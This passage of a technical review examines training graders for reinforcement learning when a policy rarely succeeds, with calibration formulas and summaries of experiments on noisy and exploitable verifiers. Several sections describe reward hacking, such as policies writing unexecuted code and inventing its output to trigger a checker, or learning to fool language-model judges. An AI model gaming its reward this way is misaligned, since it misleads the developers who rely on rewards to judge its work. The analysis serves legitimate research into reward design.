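The two results are compatible for three reasons. First, Yang and colleagues still had plenty of data after balancing, since a quarter of their large dataset was correct, but a balanced set with three positives has only six examples. Second, Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the loss for their linear probes so that both classes had the same total influence. With 3 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counts as much as about 583 negatives, so a probe gains nothing by calling everything negative. Third, AUC depends only on the order of the scores.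 A probe that gives everything a low score can still rank perfectly, while a grader that has to answer "True" or "False" is not evaluated on ranking.

A developer can keep every failure in the training set and still reduce the failures' total influence by giving each one less weight. *RL Tango* does this in reinforcement learning by multiplying each example's advantage by a factor inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples in its class (success or failure). If failures outnumber successes nine to one, each success counts three times as much as a failure, which cuts the failures' total influence from nine times that of the successes to three times.

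Keeping the failures matters more as the pass rate falls, because a useful grader needs a very low false positive rate. Suppose a developer labels 100,000 attempts at a task with a 0.1% pass rate, then balances the classes by discarding 99,800 failures. This leaves 100 successes and 100 failures. Even if the grader rejected all 100 remaining failures, the 3/n rule would only establish a false positive rate below 3%, but the rate must be 0.09% for half the acceptances to be correct. The discarded failures include the unusual, convincing ones that are most useful for training the grader.

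A grader can't learn from extra failures what other successes look like, though. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the probes trained on 1 to 10 positives and all the negatives caught 3.1 percentage points less of the spam, at a false positive rate of 1%, than those trained on balanced data.

They also had a language model write more spam. Doubling the positives with synthetic examples helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but ten or twenty times as many made performance worse, probably because the probes learned the style of the synthetic examples. This approach is harder to use for code, because spam is easy to write, while writing more correct programs requires solving the problem that the policy can't solve.

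### Correcting the grader's probabilities

Balancing also changes what a grader's probabilities mean. A grader trained on equal numbers of successes and failures learns to start from a 50% chance that an unfamiliar attempt is correct, which is far too high if the policy succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

The correction follows from Bayes' rule and is easiest in odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A well-calibrated grader's odds are the product of the odds of success in its training set and the strength of the evidence in the attempt. Only the first factor changes with the pass rate. If s is the share of successes in the training set, then

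corrected odds = stated odds × [p / (1 − p)] / [s / (1 − s)]

A grader trained on balanced data might give a program a 95% chance of being correct, which is odds of 0.95/0.05 = 19. The training odds are 1, and at a pass rate of 0.1% the true odds are 1/999. Dividing the grader's odds by the training odds and multiplying by the true odds gives 19/999 = 0.019, or a probability of 1.9%. If 15% of the training programs had been correct, the training odds would have been 0.176 and the same 95% would have become 9.7%.

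| Stated by a grader trained on balanced data | True pass rate 10% | True pass rate 1% | True pass rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 68% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

The correction doesn't change the ranking of attempts at a given task, so it has no effect on best-of-n. It does matter when the score is used as the reward. At a pass rate of 0.1%, an attempt scored at 95% before correction has a 1.9% chance of being right, while one scored at 99.9% has a 50% chance. A policy trained on the uncorrected scores gets almost the same reward for both, so training does little to favor the second.

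The formula assumes that the training successes resemble the policy's own successes, and the training failures its own failures. Supplied solutions may not resemble the policy's successes, and because Deng and colleagues deliberately oversample near misses, their training failures would not resemble the policy's failures.

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) measured how the ratio of successes to failures in the training data affects a grader's scores. Their graders judge software-engineering agents, which are language models that fix a reported problem in a code repository over many steps. The grader reads the record of a run and gives the probability that the fix works. They varied this ratio while keeping the amount of training data fixed, and graded runs by two agents on 500 tasks. Calibration error is the average gap between the grader's probability and the actual share of successes.

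| Successes to failures in training | AUC, weaker agent | Calibration error, weaker agent | AUC, stronger agent | Calibration error, stronger agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 0.755 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 0.734 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 0.736 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 0.742 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 0.738 | 0.541 |

The ranking hardly changed, but the calibration error rose more than fourfold from the first row to the last. The formula predicts this kind of effect. At 1:8, only 11% of the training runs succeeded, while the two agents succeeded in 52% and 67% of the test runs, so the grader's probabilities would be much too low. Shum and colleagues chose the 2:1 ratio, which suits agents that succeed this often. For a policy that almost always fails, the same ratio would make the grader's probabilities far too high unless someone corrected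 them.

### Which parts of the training matter

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) avoided the majority-class shortcut by changing the task. Each grader gets a list of two to five programs and must pick the only one that passes every test, without running any of them. It can't reject them all, and random guessing is right 32% of the time. They trained graders of three sizes by reinforcement learning on 50,000 such lists, then removed one part of the training at a time.

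With the full method, the grader chose the correct program 44% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters, 65% at 7 billion and 81% at 14 billion, averaged over four tests. Replacing long reasoning with a short explanation lowered these figures to 35%, 50% and 54%, with the largest drop at 14 billion, though this comparison also changed the starting model. Training on a fixed set of judgments, instead of new ones from the current grader, lowered accuracy by 23 points for the smallest grader but by less than 7 for the largest, where it used about a fifth of the compute.

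A third variant was trained only on the grader's correct judgments. It lost about 12.6 points at every size, and training became unstable for the larger graders. This variant excluded the grader's mistakes, not failed programs, so the result doesn't show how many failed programs a training set should contain.

In the training lists, every wrong program failed at least half of its tests. The largest grader was right 88% of the time on new lists of that kind, but only 67% of the time when the wrong programs passed between 70% and 90% of their tests. Long reasoning helped with these near misses, but learning from newly generated judgments barely changed the two larger graders' choices.

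The list format also depends on each list containing a correct program. At a pass rate of 0.1%, 99.5% of lists of five attempts would contain none, and the grader would still have to pick one. In a practical test with 16 attempts per problem, the base solver was right 15.6% of the time, and the researchers' graders raised that to 16.6–24.8%. Choosing programs by running the tests would have given 26.2%.

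### Graders for software-engineering agents

Successful runs of software-engineering agents take a lot of computation to collect, because a single run can be very long. Shum and colleagues' grader had to be able to read 128,000 tokens to score 99% of runs. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) describes a grader trained on equal numbers of successful and failed runs, with at most two successes per task so that easy tasks would not dominate. Using such a grader to choose among several runs raised the share of issues fixed on SWE-bench Lite from 10% to 13.3% for a 7-billion-parameter agent, and from 19.7% to 26.3% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

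*Dockerless* (2026) instead caps the number of failures per success. Its grader learns from written investigations of proposed code changes, but only those whose verdict matches the result of running hidden tests. This filter can't remove an investigation that correctly rejects a change but bases the rejection on a bug that doesn't exist. DeepSeek found the same loophole in its proof grader.

Ordinary use of coding agents provides even fewer labels, since users rarely confirm whether a change worked. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) partly makes up for this shortage with 24 behavioural features that can be read from the record of any run. It trains a grader to predict these features for every run, and the outcome for the few runs where it is known. On SWE-bench, where reranking could make a difference, using this grader to choose among eight runs beat choosing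 at random by 15.9 points. The features are available even if every run fails, but only the known outcomes link them to success.

The amount of training data matters as well as the ratio. Shum and colleagues found that graders trained on fewer than 5,000 runs could get worse at selecting a correct run as the number of candidates grew, because a single wrong run with a very high score can be chosen over all the correct ones. A grader trained on 500 runs had a calibration error of 0.481, seven times that of one trained on 100,000.

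They also used their graders as rewards, and found that a grader's success at selection didn't predict its success in reinforcement learning. Two early graders improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but one had a 0.095 higher AUC and a third of the other's calibration error. Training with that grader improved the agent steadily, while training with the other eventually collapsed.

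In later experiments, the researchers trained agents with rewards from a good grader, a poorly calibrated one, or the exact checker, which ran each task's tests. On SWE-bench Live, a set of recent issues, agents trained with the good grader solved 20.4% of the tasks, compared with 12.0% for the poor grader and 20.0% for the checker. The poor grader was also worse at telling successes from failures, so calibration may not fully explain the gap. Adding the good grader's score to the test result worked best, at 22.4%. This combined reward can differ between two failed runs, so a group in which every run fails still produces a gradient, though the direction of that gradient depends largely on the learned grader.

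## What reinforcement learning does when the grader accepts wrong answers

A grader that is good at choosing among finished programs can still fail as a reward, because reinforcement learning changes the programs the grader evaluates. Whether training makes an answer more likely depends on how often the grader accepts it.

Sort the possible answers to one problem into kinds. Let x_i be the probability that an attempt is of kind i, and let a_i be the share of such attempts that the grader accepts. An acceptance earns 1 and a rejection earns 0, so the average reward ā is the sum of x_j · a_j over all kinds. The *natural policy gradient* is a policy gradient that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, not its parameters. If the policy can adjust each kind separately, a small step changes the logarithm of x_i in proportion to the advantage, a_i − ā. Hence

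dx_i/dt = x_i · (a_i − ā)

where t is the amount of training. A kind grows if the grader accepts it more often than average and shrinks if it accepts it less often. Comparing two kinds cancels ā, so the ratio of kind i to kind j changes by a factor of e^((a_i − a_j)·t).

### Random errors mostly slow training

Suppose the grader's errors are random: it accepts any correct answer with probability TPR and any wrong answer with probability FPR, drawn afresh each time. There are then only two kinds, correct and wrong, and ā = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR. Substituting this into the equation gives

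dp/dt = p · (1 − p) · (TPR − FPR)

Correct answers become more common whenever the grader's true positive rate (TPR) exceeds its false positive rate (FPR), and the difference, J, determines how fast. A policy that starts at a pass rate of 0.1% reaches 50% at t = 6.9/J. That is t = 6.9 with an exact checker (J = 1) and t = 7.8 with a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones (J = 0.88). Training takes only 14% longer with the imperfect grader, even though just 4% of the answers it accepts at the start are correct. The grader accepts different wrong answers each time, so no particular mistake becomes more common relative to the others.

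The equation describes the average over very many attempts, but individual updates would be extremely noisy because the grader would accept so few correct answers at the start. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Rad and colleagues derived the same factor J and found roughly the predicted pattern in code generation, except that false acceptances harmed training more than false rejections at the same J.

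### A mistake that always passes

Now suppose the grader accepts correct answers, but also always accepts one recognisable mistake, and rejects everything else. The policy starts out giving correct answers 0.1% of the time and the accepted mistake 1% of the time.

If the grader also accepts every correct answer, correct answers and accepted wrong answers grow at the same rate, so their ratio stays at 1 to 10. Training ends when the rejected answers are gone, leaving 1/11 of attempts (9.1%) correct. This equals the grader's precision on the base policy's attempts, because training has only removed what the grader rejects. If the grader's errors had been random, with the same initial false positive rate of 1%, correct answers would have taken over completely.

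If the grader accepts only 90% of correct answers, the correct answers die out. The pass rate first climbs to 4.4% as correct answers and the accepted mistake both displace the other wrong answers. The accepted mistake then displaces the correct answers too, and by t = 46 the pass rate is back at 0.1% and still falling. The average reward rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal the decline. Rejecting one correct answer in ten would do little harm if the grader didn't also accept a mistake.

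Real training could easily produce a worse result. About 15% of groups of 16 answers would contain the accepted mistake and 1.6% would contain a correct answer, so chance alone could keep correct answers from becoming more common. An ordinary policy gradient on a table of answer probabilities also favours whichever kind of accepted answer is more common, which would push the final pass rate below 9.1%.

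### Injecting errors into an arithmetic checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both types of error by deliberately breaking an exact checker for problems that required adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four attempts per problem. Because the true answer was always available, they could track real accuracy alongside the reward.

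This table shows accuracy on 500 new problems, with one attempt each:

| Checker used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
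| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and false rejections mainly delayed learning. Even a checker that rejected every correct answer in English only caused a longer delay, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. Switching languages this way requires some accepted answers at the start, and a policy with a 0.1% pass rate might never produce one.

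Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. When the checker accepted near misses, its false positive rate approached 100% by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, and learning stalled.

The two trigger words had different effects because different behaviour came with them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly sound working, while models rewarded for "python" wrote code that was never run and then made up its output. The equation predicts a plateau rather than this collapse, because it keeps the ratio between two kinds of answer fixed when the grader always accepts both. But a network uses the same parameters for many answers, and rewarding unexecuted code apparently made the models less likely to calculate.

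To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average true advantage of the attempts that contain it. It is positive if those attempts are more often correct than the rest of their group. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word triggers. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of initial attempts | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy in training |
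|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, but only the more frequent one ruined training. The rarer one became less common as the model learned to solve the problems. A phrase's frequency matters relative to the frequency of correct answers, which was about one in five attempts at the start of training. If one attempt in a thousand were correct, a phrase found in 5.9% of attempts would be 59 times as common as correct answers.

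### Why the initial error rate predicted so little

One experiment halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those above the true value or only those below it. This lowered the initial false positive rate but made the final result worse, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues attribute the worse result to a steady push towards overestimating or underestimating. A model that can't calculate exactly does best by aiming for the middle of the accepted range, because small errors in either direction still pass. The middle is the true value when the range is symmetric, but it lies above or below the true value when the range is one-sided.

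The initial rate also doesn't predict what the policy will learn to produce. An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw in the checker had no effect on it. The same model generally collapsed when the checker accepted near misses, whereas the two base models only plateaued.

It also matters how often the grader accepts the mistake. When "python" triggered acceptance only 50% of the time, the models stopped exploiting it and training was nearly normal. At 80%, Qwen began to collapse but started recovering after about step 100. The growth equation predicts this sort of recovery. A mistake accepted 80% of the time can spread while successes are few, but correct answers, which always pass, eventually overtake it.

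Using the exact checker on one step in ten meant that runs that had plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. If a policy almost never succeeds, every attempt would fail in most of the groups scored by the exact checker, so those steps would give little or no correction.

### Random flips in code tests

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about a different type of error. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset, with three tests per problem and 16 attempts per group. The reward was the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, they reversed all of a group's test results with probability q, making a new random draw each time the problem came up.

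Reversing every result in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability q, the average update is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q times the correct one. J also equals 1 − 2q for these errors.

| Chance of reversing a group | Average update, relative to exact tests | Best validation score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 90.0% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 89.4% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 89.6% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 88.0% |
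| 40% | 0.2 | 81.7% |
| 50% | 0 | 59.9% |

The untrained model scored 48.7%. It still improved at 50% noise because the reward still penalized leaving out the code block, so the model kept learning the right format. The validation set had only 90 problems, and each noise level had three to six runs. At fixed late checkpoints, the 95% interval for the effect of 20% noise ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

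Reversing a whole group is also the least harmful kind of noise for a policy that always fails. If all 16 programs fail every test, they still get the same reward after the reversal, so the gradient stays at zero. Reversing each program's result separately with 10% probability would reward at least one failure in 81% of such groups. Even on these fairly easy problems, the separate reversals lowered the best score to 86.4%.

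The two papers are compatible. Egashira and colleagues also found that random errors mostly cause delays, and Plesner and colleagues say their controlled experiments don't cover persistent mistakes. When they replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter language model that predicted the results, the score peaked at 70.4% and fell to 65.2% while the reward from that model kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score reached 87.1%. These were single runs, but the smaller judge's result looks much more like the effect of systematic errors than of random ones.

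Neither paper tested models with success rates near zero. The arithmetic models started at 16% to 21% correct, and the code models passed about half of the tests or more. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, dropped every problem that the model failed in all 16 trial attempts and gave a fixed share of the rest wrong reference answers. On mathematics, Llama's accuracy on new problems fell once half the reference answers were wrong, but its training reward was similar whatever the share, which suggests that it memorised the wrong answers.

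### Leaky tests that developers already use

Natural errors in test suites are persistent, because a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter code model on 250 MBPP problems, in an experiment whose main analyses were preregistered. Five runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and five used about a hundred automatically generated tests per problem. Each run lasted 400 steps.

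Reward during training was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests, but performance on new problems was almost the same. Models trained on the larger test suites scored 0.20 points higher on those problems, and the 95% upper bound on that advantage was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set in advance. However, either kind of training improved the model by only about two points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be over a third of the gain.

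The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite also stayed flat during training. The equation predicts this when the tests always accept both correct programs and a certain set of wrong ones, because both groups grow together. Zhang examined eleven persistent errors. For nine of them, among programs that passed the original tests, untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs at least as often as trained ones, which suggests that training selected existing mistakes rather than creating new ones.

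Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger suite and confirmed that 48% were wrong. Many of the others failed because of defects in the added tests. In 11.9% of groups with an accepted program, every accepted program failed the larger suite, so the positive update reinforced only suspect code. The comparable figure in the earlier example with a pass rate of 0.1% was about 95%.

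Zhang could predict where the false rewards would fall by sampling 16 programs per problem before training and checking which ones passed only the original tests. The results of this audit had a correlation of 0.80 with later false rewards. But the audit needs accepted programs to examine, so it works poorly on hard problems. For one problem, the audit found only one accepted program, which was correct, yet more than half of the programs rewarded in training were wrong.

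### How often real graders err

*Checking the Checkers* compiles error rates from 58 studies. Three of its entries, with the last two columns calculated from the measured rates, show how differently graders for mathematics behave:

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J | Precision at a 0.1% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 100% |
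| Language-model verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 0.25% |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 3.0% |

The wrong answers given to the reward model were artificially corrupted, so its 2.0% error rate may not apply to a policy's own mistakes. If all these errors were random, each grader would eventually train the policy, but the language-model verifier would take about twice as long as an exact checker.

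The review concludes that the type of error matters more than the error rate, and that the worst errors are those a policy can learn to trigger. Language-model judges often have such weaknesses. Some accept responses that contain no real solution, and in one experiment on MATH, five of ten runs collapsed after the policy learned what its judge would accept. Similar failures appear on tasks without exact answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), every policy eventually earned almost the maximum reward from its training judge. A stronger judge rated the policies well if their training judge reasoned before giving a verdict, and poorly if it did not. However, *Checking the Checkers* notes that the policies trained with reasoning judges had also learned to fool the stronger judge.

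Training with a grader can make a policy worse even if the grader does well on an accuracy test. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems whose answers are matrices, equations and similar objects, using graders that compared each answer with a reference.

| Grader | Agreement with people on 168 disputed answers | Average benchmark score after training |
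|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 13.3% |
| Rule-based checker | 6.0% | 16.3% |
| Fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model | 82.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 31.8% |

The disputed answers were those on which the rule-based checker and a strong language model disagreed, which explains the checker's 6.0%. Judging from its scores, the fine-tuned model accepted 93% of the correct answers and about 15% of the wrong ones. If errors at those rates were random, J would be nearly 0.8 and training would only take longer. But the policy ended below its starting point, so the errors were probably systematic or became more frequent as the policy changed. On an easier dataset with mostly numerical answers, the same grader raised the average to 29.9%, close to the 30.5% from GPT-OSS-120B.

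A rising benchmark score doesn't prove that the reward was informative. Checking the Checkers describes an experiment in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. J is zero for random rewards, so the equation predicts no progress. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why Qwen improved. It may have seen the test problems, the algorithm may have amplified habits it already had, or stronger models may benefit more. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

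### Trusting rejections but not acceptances

Because tests can prove a program wrong but not right, Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, learn only from rejections. Their method, NOPO, makes rejected answers less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. For a group of G attempts, c of which pass the checks, it minimises

(c/G) · (1/G) · Σ (2/β) · ln(1 + (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β)

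where the sum covers the rejected answers y, π is the current policy, π_ref is the frozen base model and β is 0.1. The loss falls as rejected answers become less likely than they were under the base model. Its push weakens as this happens, and has halved by the time an answer is about 59,000 times less likely than before. This keeps training from suppressing the same failures forever.

The factor c/G scales the push by the share of accepted attempts. If every attempt fails, c is 0 and the group has no effect, so the zero-reward barrier remains. Xu and colleagues included this factor because failures show what to avoid but not what to do instead. They also tested the method without the factor, so that groups of failures push at full strength. With an 8-billion-parameter model, average pass@16 on five benchmarks was 49.4% without the factor and 52.1% with it.

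They trained Qwen3 models on programming problems with only the few public tests, then evaluated them with fuller suites. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Benchmark | Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Base model | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| CodeContests | GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| CodeContests | NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |
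| LiveCodeBench | Base model | 26.0% | 34.4% | 42.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | GRPO | 29.4% | 36.2% | 41.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | NOPO | 25.3% | 39.6% | 50.9% |

NOPO barely changed the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but it made the attempts more varied, so many more problems were solved at least once in 512 attempts. GRPO did the opposite. For a policy that almost never succeeds, finding a first success may matter more than average accuracy, but someone still has to identify the correct attempt among the 512.

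Xu and colleagues tested the models on the same problems they had trained them on, although the training did not use the hidden tests. Some of the benefit carried over to Codeforces problems, where pass@16 rose from 22.9% to 32.1% after training on CodeContests.

Lowering the probability of sampled failures can, in principle, raise the probability of a success that the policy never sampled, because probabilities add up to 1. If training eliminated failures that make up 90% of the probability and left everything else in proportion, a pass rate of 0.1% would rise to 1%. But every unsampled failure would also become ten times as likely, and a correct answer with a probability of one in a billion would still be too unlikely to sample in practice. A network may also not keep the remaining answers in proportion.

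On CodeContests, the NOPO model solved 40 problems that the base model had failed in all 512 attempts, and it failed only two that the base model had solved. That difference is too lopsided to be luck, but 512 failures only show that the base model's pass rate on a problem was below about 0.6%, so it could still have been above zero. The fuller test suites averaged 12 tests per problem, so some of the 40 solutions may also be wrong programs that passed. The results are good evidence that NOPO makes rare successes more common, but not that it can teach a model to solve problems it had no chance of solving. When every attempt at a problem fails the checks, any improvement on that problem has to come from training on others.

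When success is rare, a grader's rejections also look more reliable than they are, because even a grader that rejects everything is almost always right. If a grader rejected most of the correct answers and accepted a few wrong ones, NOPO would make the correct answers less likely. This can't happen if the grader rejects only answers that fail a valid test, since correct answers would pass, but it can happen when a language model judges the answers. On olympiad mathematics, where the policy graded its own solutions, it caught only 9% to 13% of wrong answers, and NOPO did about as well as GRPO.

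### Training the grader on the current policy's answers

Another remedy is to keep training the grader on the policy's current mistakes. Aggarwal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model as a grader on problems with known answers, then used its comparisons of several answers as the reward for a policy. Graders trained on the policy's own outputs produced better policies than graders trained on other outputs. They also outperformed graders that were only prompted, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B. A later section covers comparisons of frozen and retrained graders on Atari games.

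In the example with an accepted mistake, retraining the grader would work well because the mistake becomes easy to find. When it makes up 91% of attempts, labelling a hundred attempts would turn up about 91 instances of it and nine correct answers. The retrained grader could then reject the mistake, and the policy would continue from a pass rate of 9% instead of 0.1%. Timing matters more if the old grader rejects a tenth of correct answers, because the pass rate then peaks at 4.4% before falling. Retraining near the peak preserves most of that progress, which is lost entirely if retraining comes too late.

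The labels must come from a source other than the grader, and at the start the policy produces few successes to label. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter judge that graded a 1.7-billion-parameter policy without seeing reference answers. On problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, when only 17% were. In a single run of 50 steps, the policy learned less from this judge than from the answer key. The proposed next step is to recalibrate the judge on a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. At a pass rate of 17%, about 17 of those answers would be correct, but at 0.1% there is a 90% chance that none would be.

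## Image, video and protein generators with few valid samples

Correct labels are harder to get in some fields than in others. People can judge whether an image matches its description, and a program can check a puzzle solved on video, but only a laboratory test can show that a designed protein works. The harder labels are to get, the more a developer has to rely on a learned grader, and the harder it is to find the grader's errors.

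### Reinforcement learning on an image generator

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each of a series of steps. To apply reinforcement learning, researchers treat each step as an action. The policy receives the prompt c, the step number and the current noisy image x_t, and draws a slightly cleaner image x_{t−1} from a normal distribution whose mean the network predicts. Every step therefore has a probability that training can raise or lower. The finished image x_0 earns a reward R, and in its simplest form the update is

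R(x_0, c) · Σ_t ∇ ln π(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

The sum covers all the steps, so each step gets the same credit for the final image, whether or not it mattered. This method is called denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO).

In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) tried to improve their base policy, the open image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, on prompts it handles badly, such as "a whale riding a bike" or "brown banana". The reward came from CLIP, a network that learned from captioned images to turn pictures and text into vectors. The CLIP score is the similarity between an image's vector and its prompt's vector. CLIP is a learned grader, but it learned from other data and stayed fixed while the generator was trained.

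An image counts as a success if its CLIP score is at least 0.34, a threshold chosen so that a quarter of the base policy's images reach it. A prompt is "rare" if the base policy's average score on it falls in the bottom quarter for prompts of its type. These prompts are harder than the rest, but the definition doesn't require their pass rates to be near zero, and Neupane and colleagues don't report the base policy's success rate on them. Even if the pass rate were zero, the zero-reward barrier wouldn't apply, because failed images get different CLIP scores.

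iADD changes DDPO in two ways. It updates only 5 of the 20 denoising steps at first, then 10, 15 and finally all 20, because changing fewer steps preserves more of the variety in the images. It also searches during generation. After a few steps it splits each unfinished image into four copies, which then develop differently. At three later points it predicts the finished image from each copy, scores the prediction with CLIP, duplicates promising copies and drops poor ones. Training therefore gets more high-scoring images than independent sampling would produce. The search is expensive: iADD took 7.4 GPU hours to reach the average score that DDPO reached in 2.6.

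This table shows results on prompts about animals doing human activities. AIG changes how a model samples, while the other methods train it:

| Method | Average CLIP score, all prompts | Successes on rare prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AIG | 0.353 | 17.5% |
| BranchGRPO | 0.385 | 56.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.389 | 61.7% |
| iADD | 0.383 | 78.3% |
| iADD with GRPO's group comparison | 0.413 | 88.3% |

DanceGRPO and iADD have almost the same average, but iADD succeeds more often on the rare prompts. The sample is small, though. Every percentage in the last column is a multiple of 1/120, which is consistent with five prompts with 24 images each.

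A more serious limitation is that CLIP scores determined both the reward and what counted as success, so a policy that learned to exploit CLIP's mistakes would look equally good in this table. Neupane and colleagues point out that for "a chicken playing chess", a prompt on their own list, CLIP may give a high score to a picture of cooked chicken beside a chessboard. Such a picture is probably easier to generate than one of a live chicken moving a pawn, which makes this the kind of systematic false acceptance that did lasting damage in the arithmetic experiments.

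Some independent evidence comes from 40 people who compared images from four models on 30 prompts and chose iADD's more often than those of DDPO or a later DDPO variant. But their choices reflect image quality as well as faithfulness to the prompt, so they don't show how many of the images that passed the CLIP threshold were correct.

### Rewards computed from geometry

The same study includes two tasks in which a program computes the reward. In one, the model draws scenes such as railway tracks running to the horizon. The program detects straight lines, sorts them into three groups by direction, and measures how closely the lines in each group converge on a single point. On the rare prompts, 95% of iADD's images reached the success threshold, compared with 21% for DDPO and 31% for the later variant.

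The other task is to arrange furniture in a bedroom so that a TV stand faces the bed. A program can check this exactly from the objects' coordinates, but the reward ignored whether pieces overlapped, so the policy could earn it in rooms full of collisions. In the base policy's rooms, 53.9% of objects collided with something. After training to the same level of reward, the figure was 63.4% for DDPO, 64.1% for its variant and 59.2% for iADD. iADD's figure is better than the other two, as Neupane and colleagues say, but all three methods made the rooms less realistic than before training.

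### Puzzles solved on video

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a video model with a reward that covered all the rules of the task. The model receives a picture of a Maze, FlowFree or Sokoban puzzle and generates an 81-frame video of the solution. In Maze, a path must run from start to goal without crossing walls. In FlowFree, the solver joins pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill a grid and don't cross. In Sokoban, a character pushes boxes onto targets, and a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

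The base policy, a 5-billion-parameter model, Wan2.2, solved none of the test puzzles, so Zhu and colleagues first trained it to imitate videos of solutions. A planning program made the videos by solving 10,000 puzzles of each type and rendering the solutions. After this training, the model solved two-thirds of the mazes but fewer than 3% of the other puzzles.

They then applied GRPO with groups of 16 videos. One version used a binary reward, while the other gave partial credit. The table shows the share of 1,000 test puzzles of each type that the model solved:

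| Training | Maze | FlowFree | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, 5 epochs | 66.1% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Imitation, 10 epochs | 69.0% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Imitation, 5 epochs, then binary reward | 72.9% | 2.5% | – |
| Imitation, 5 epochs, then partial credit | 72.2% | 7.9% | 6.1% |

On mazes, the binary reward worked as well as partial credit. On FlowFree, it achieved nothing in 1,000 training steps. Zhu and colleagues explain that successes were too rare for a useful comparison within a group. They say the same of Sokoban but give no figures.

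Rarity may not fully explain the result. If every FlowFree puzzle had a pass rate of 2.4%, about a third of groups of 16 would contain a success, which should have allowed some progress. As with Llama on MATH, the successes may instead have come from a few easy puzzles, with a zero-reward barrier on most of the others.

The partial-credit reward for FlowFree is a weighted sum:

R = 0.15 · valid paths + 0.35 · dots preserved + 0.30 · connected colours + 0.20 · grid filled

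Each term runs from 0 to 1. The first measures the extent to which the paths properly join their dots, the second whether the original dots are still in place, the third whether each colour forms one connected region, and the last how much of the grid the paths cover. A video that leaves every dot in place but draws nothing useful scores about 0.35. One that also connects half of the colours scores 0.50. Both videos fail, but the second now has a positive advantage over the first, much as a program can get a higher reward for passing more of its tests.

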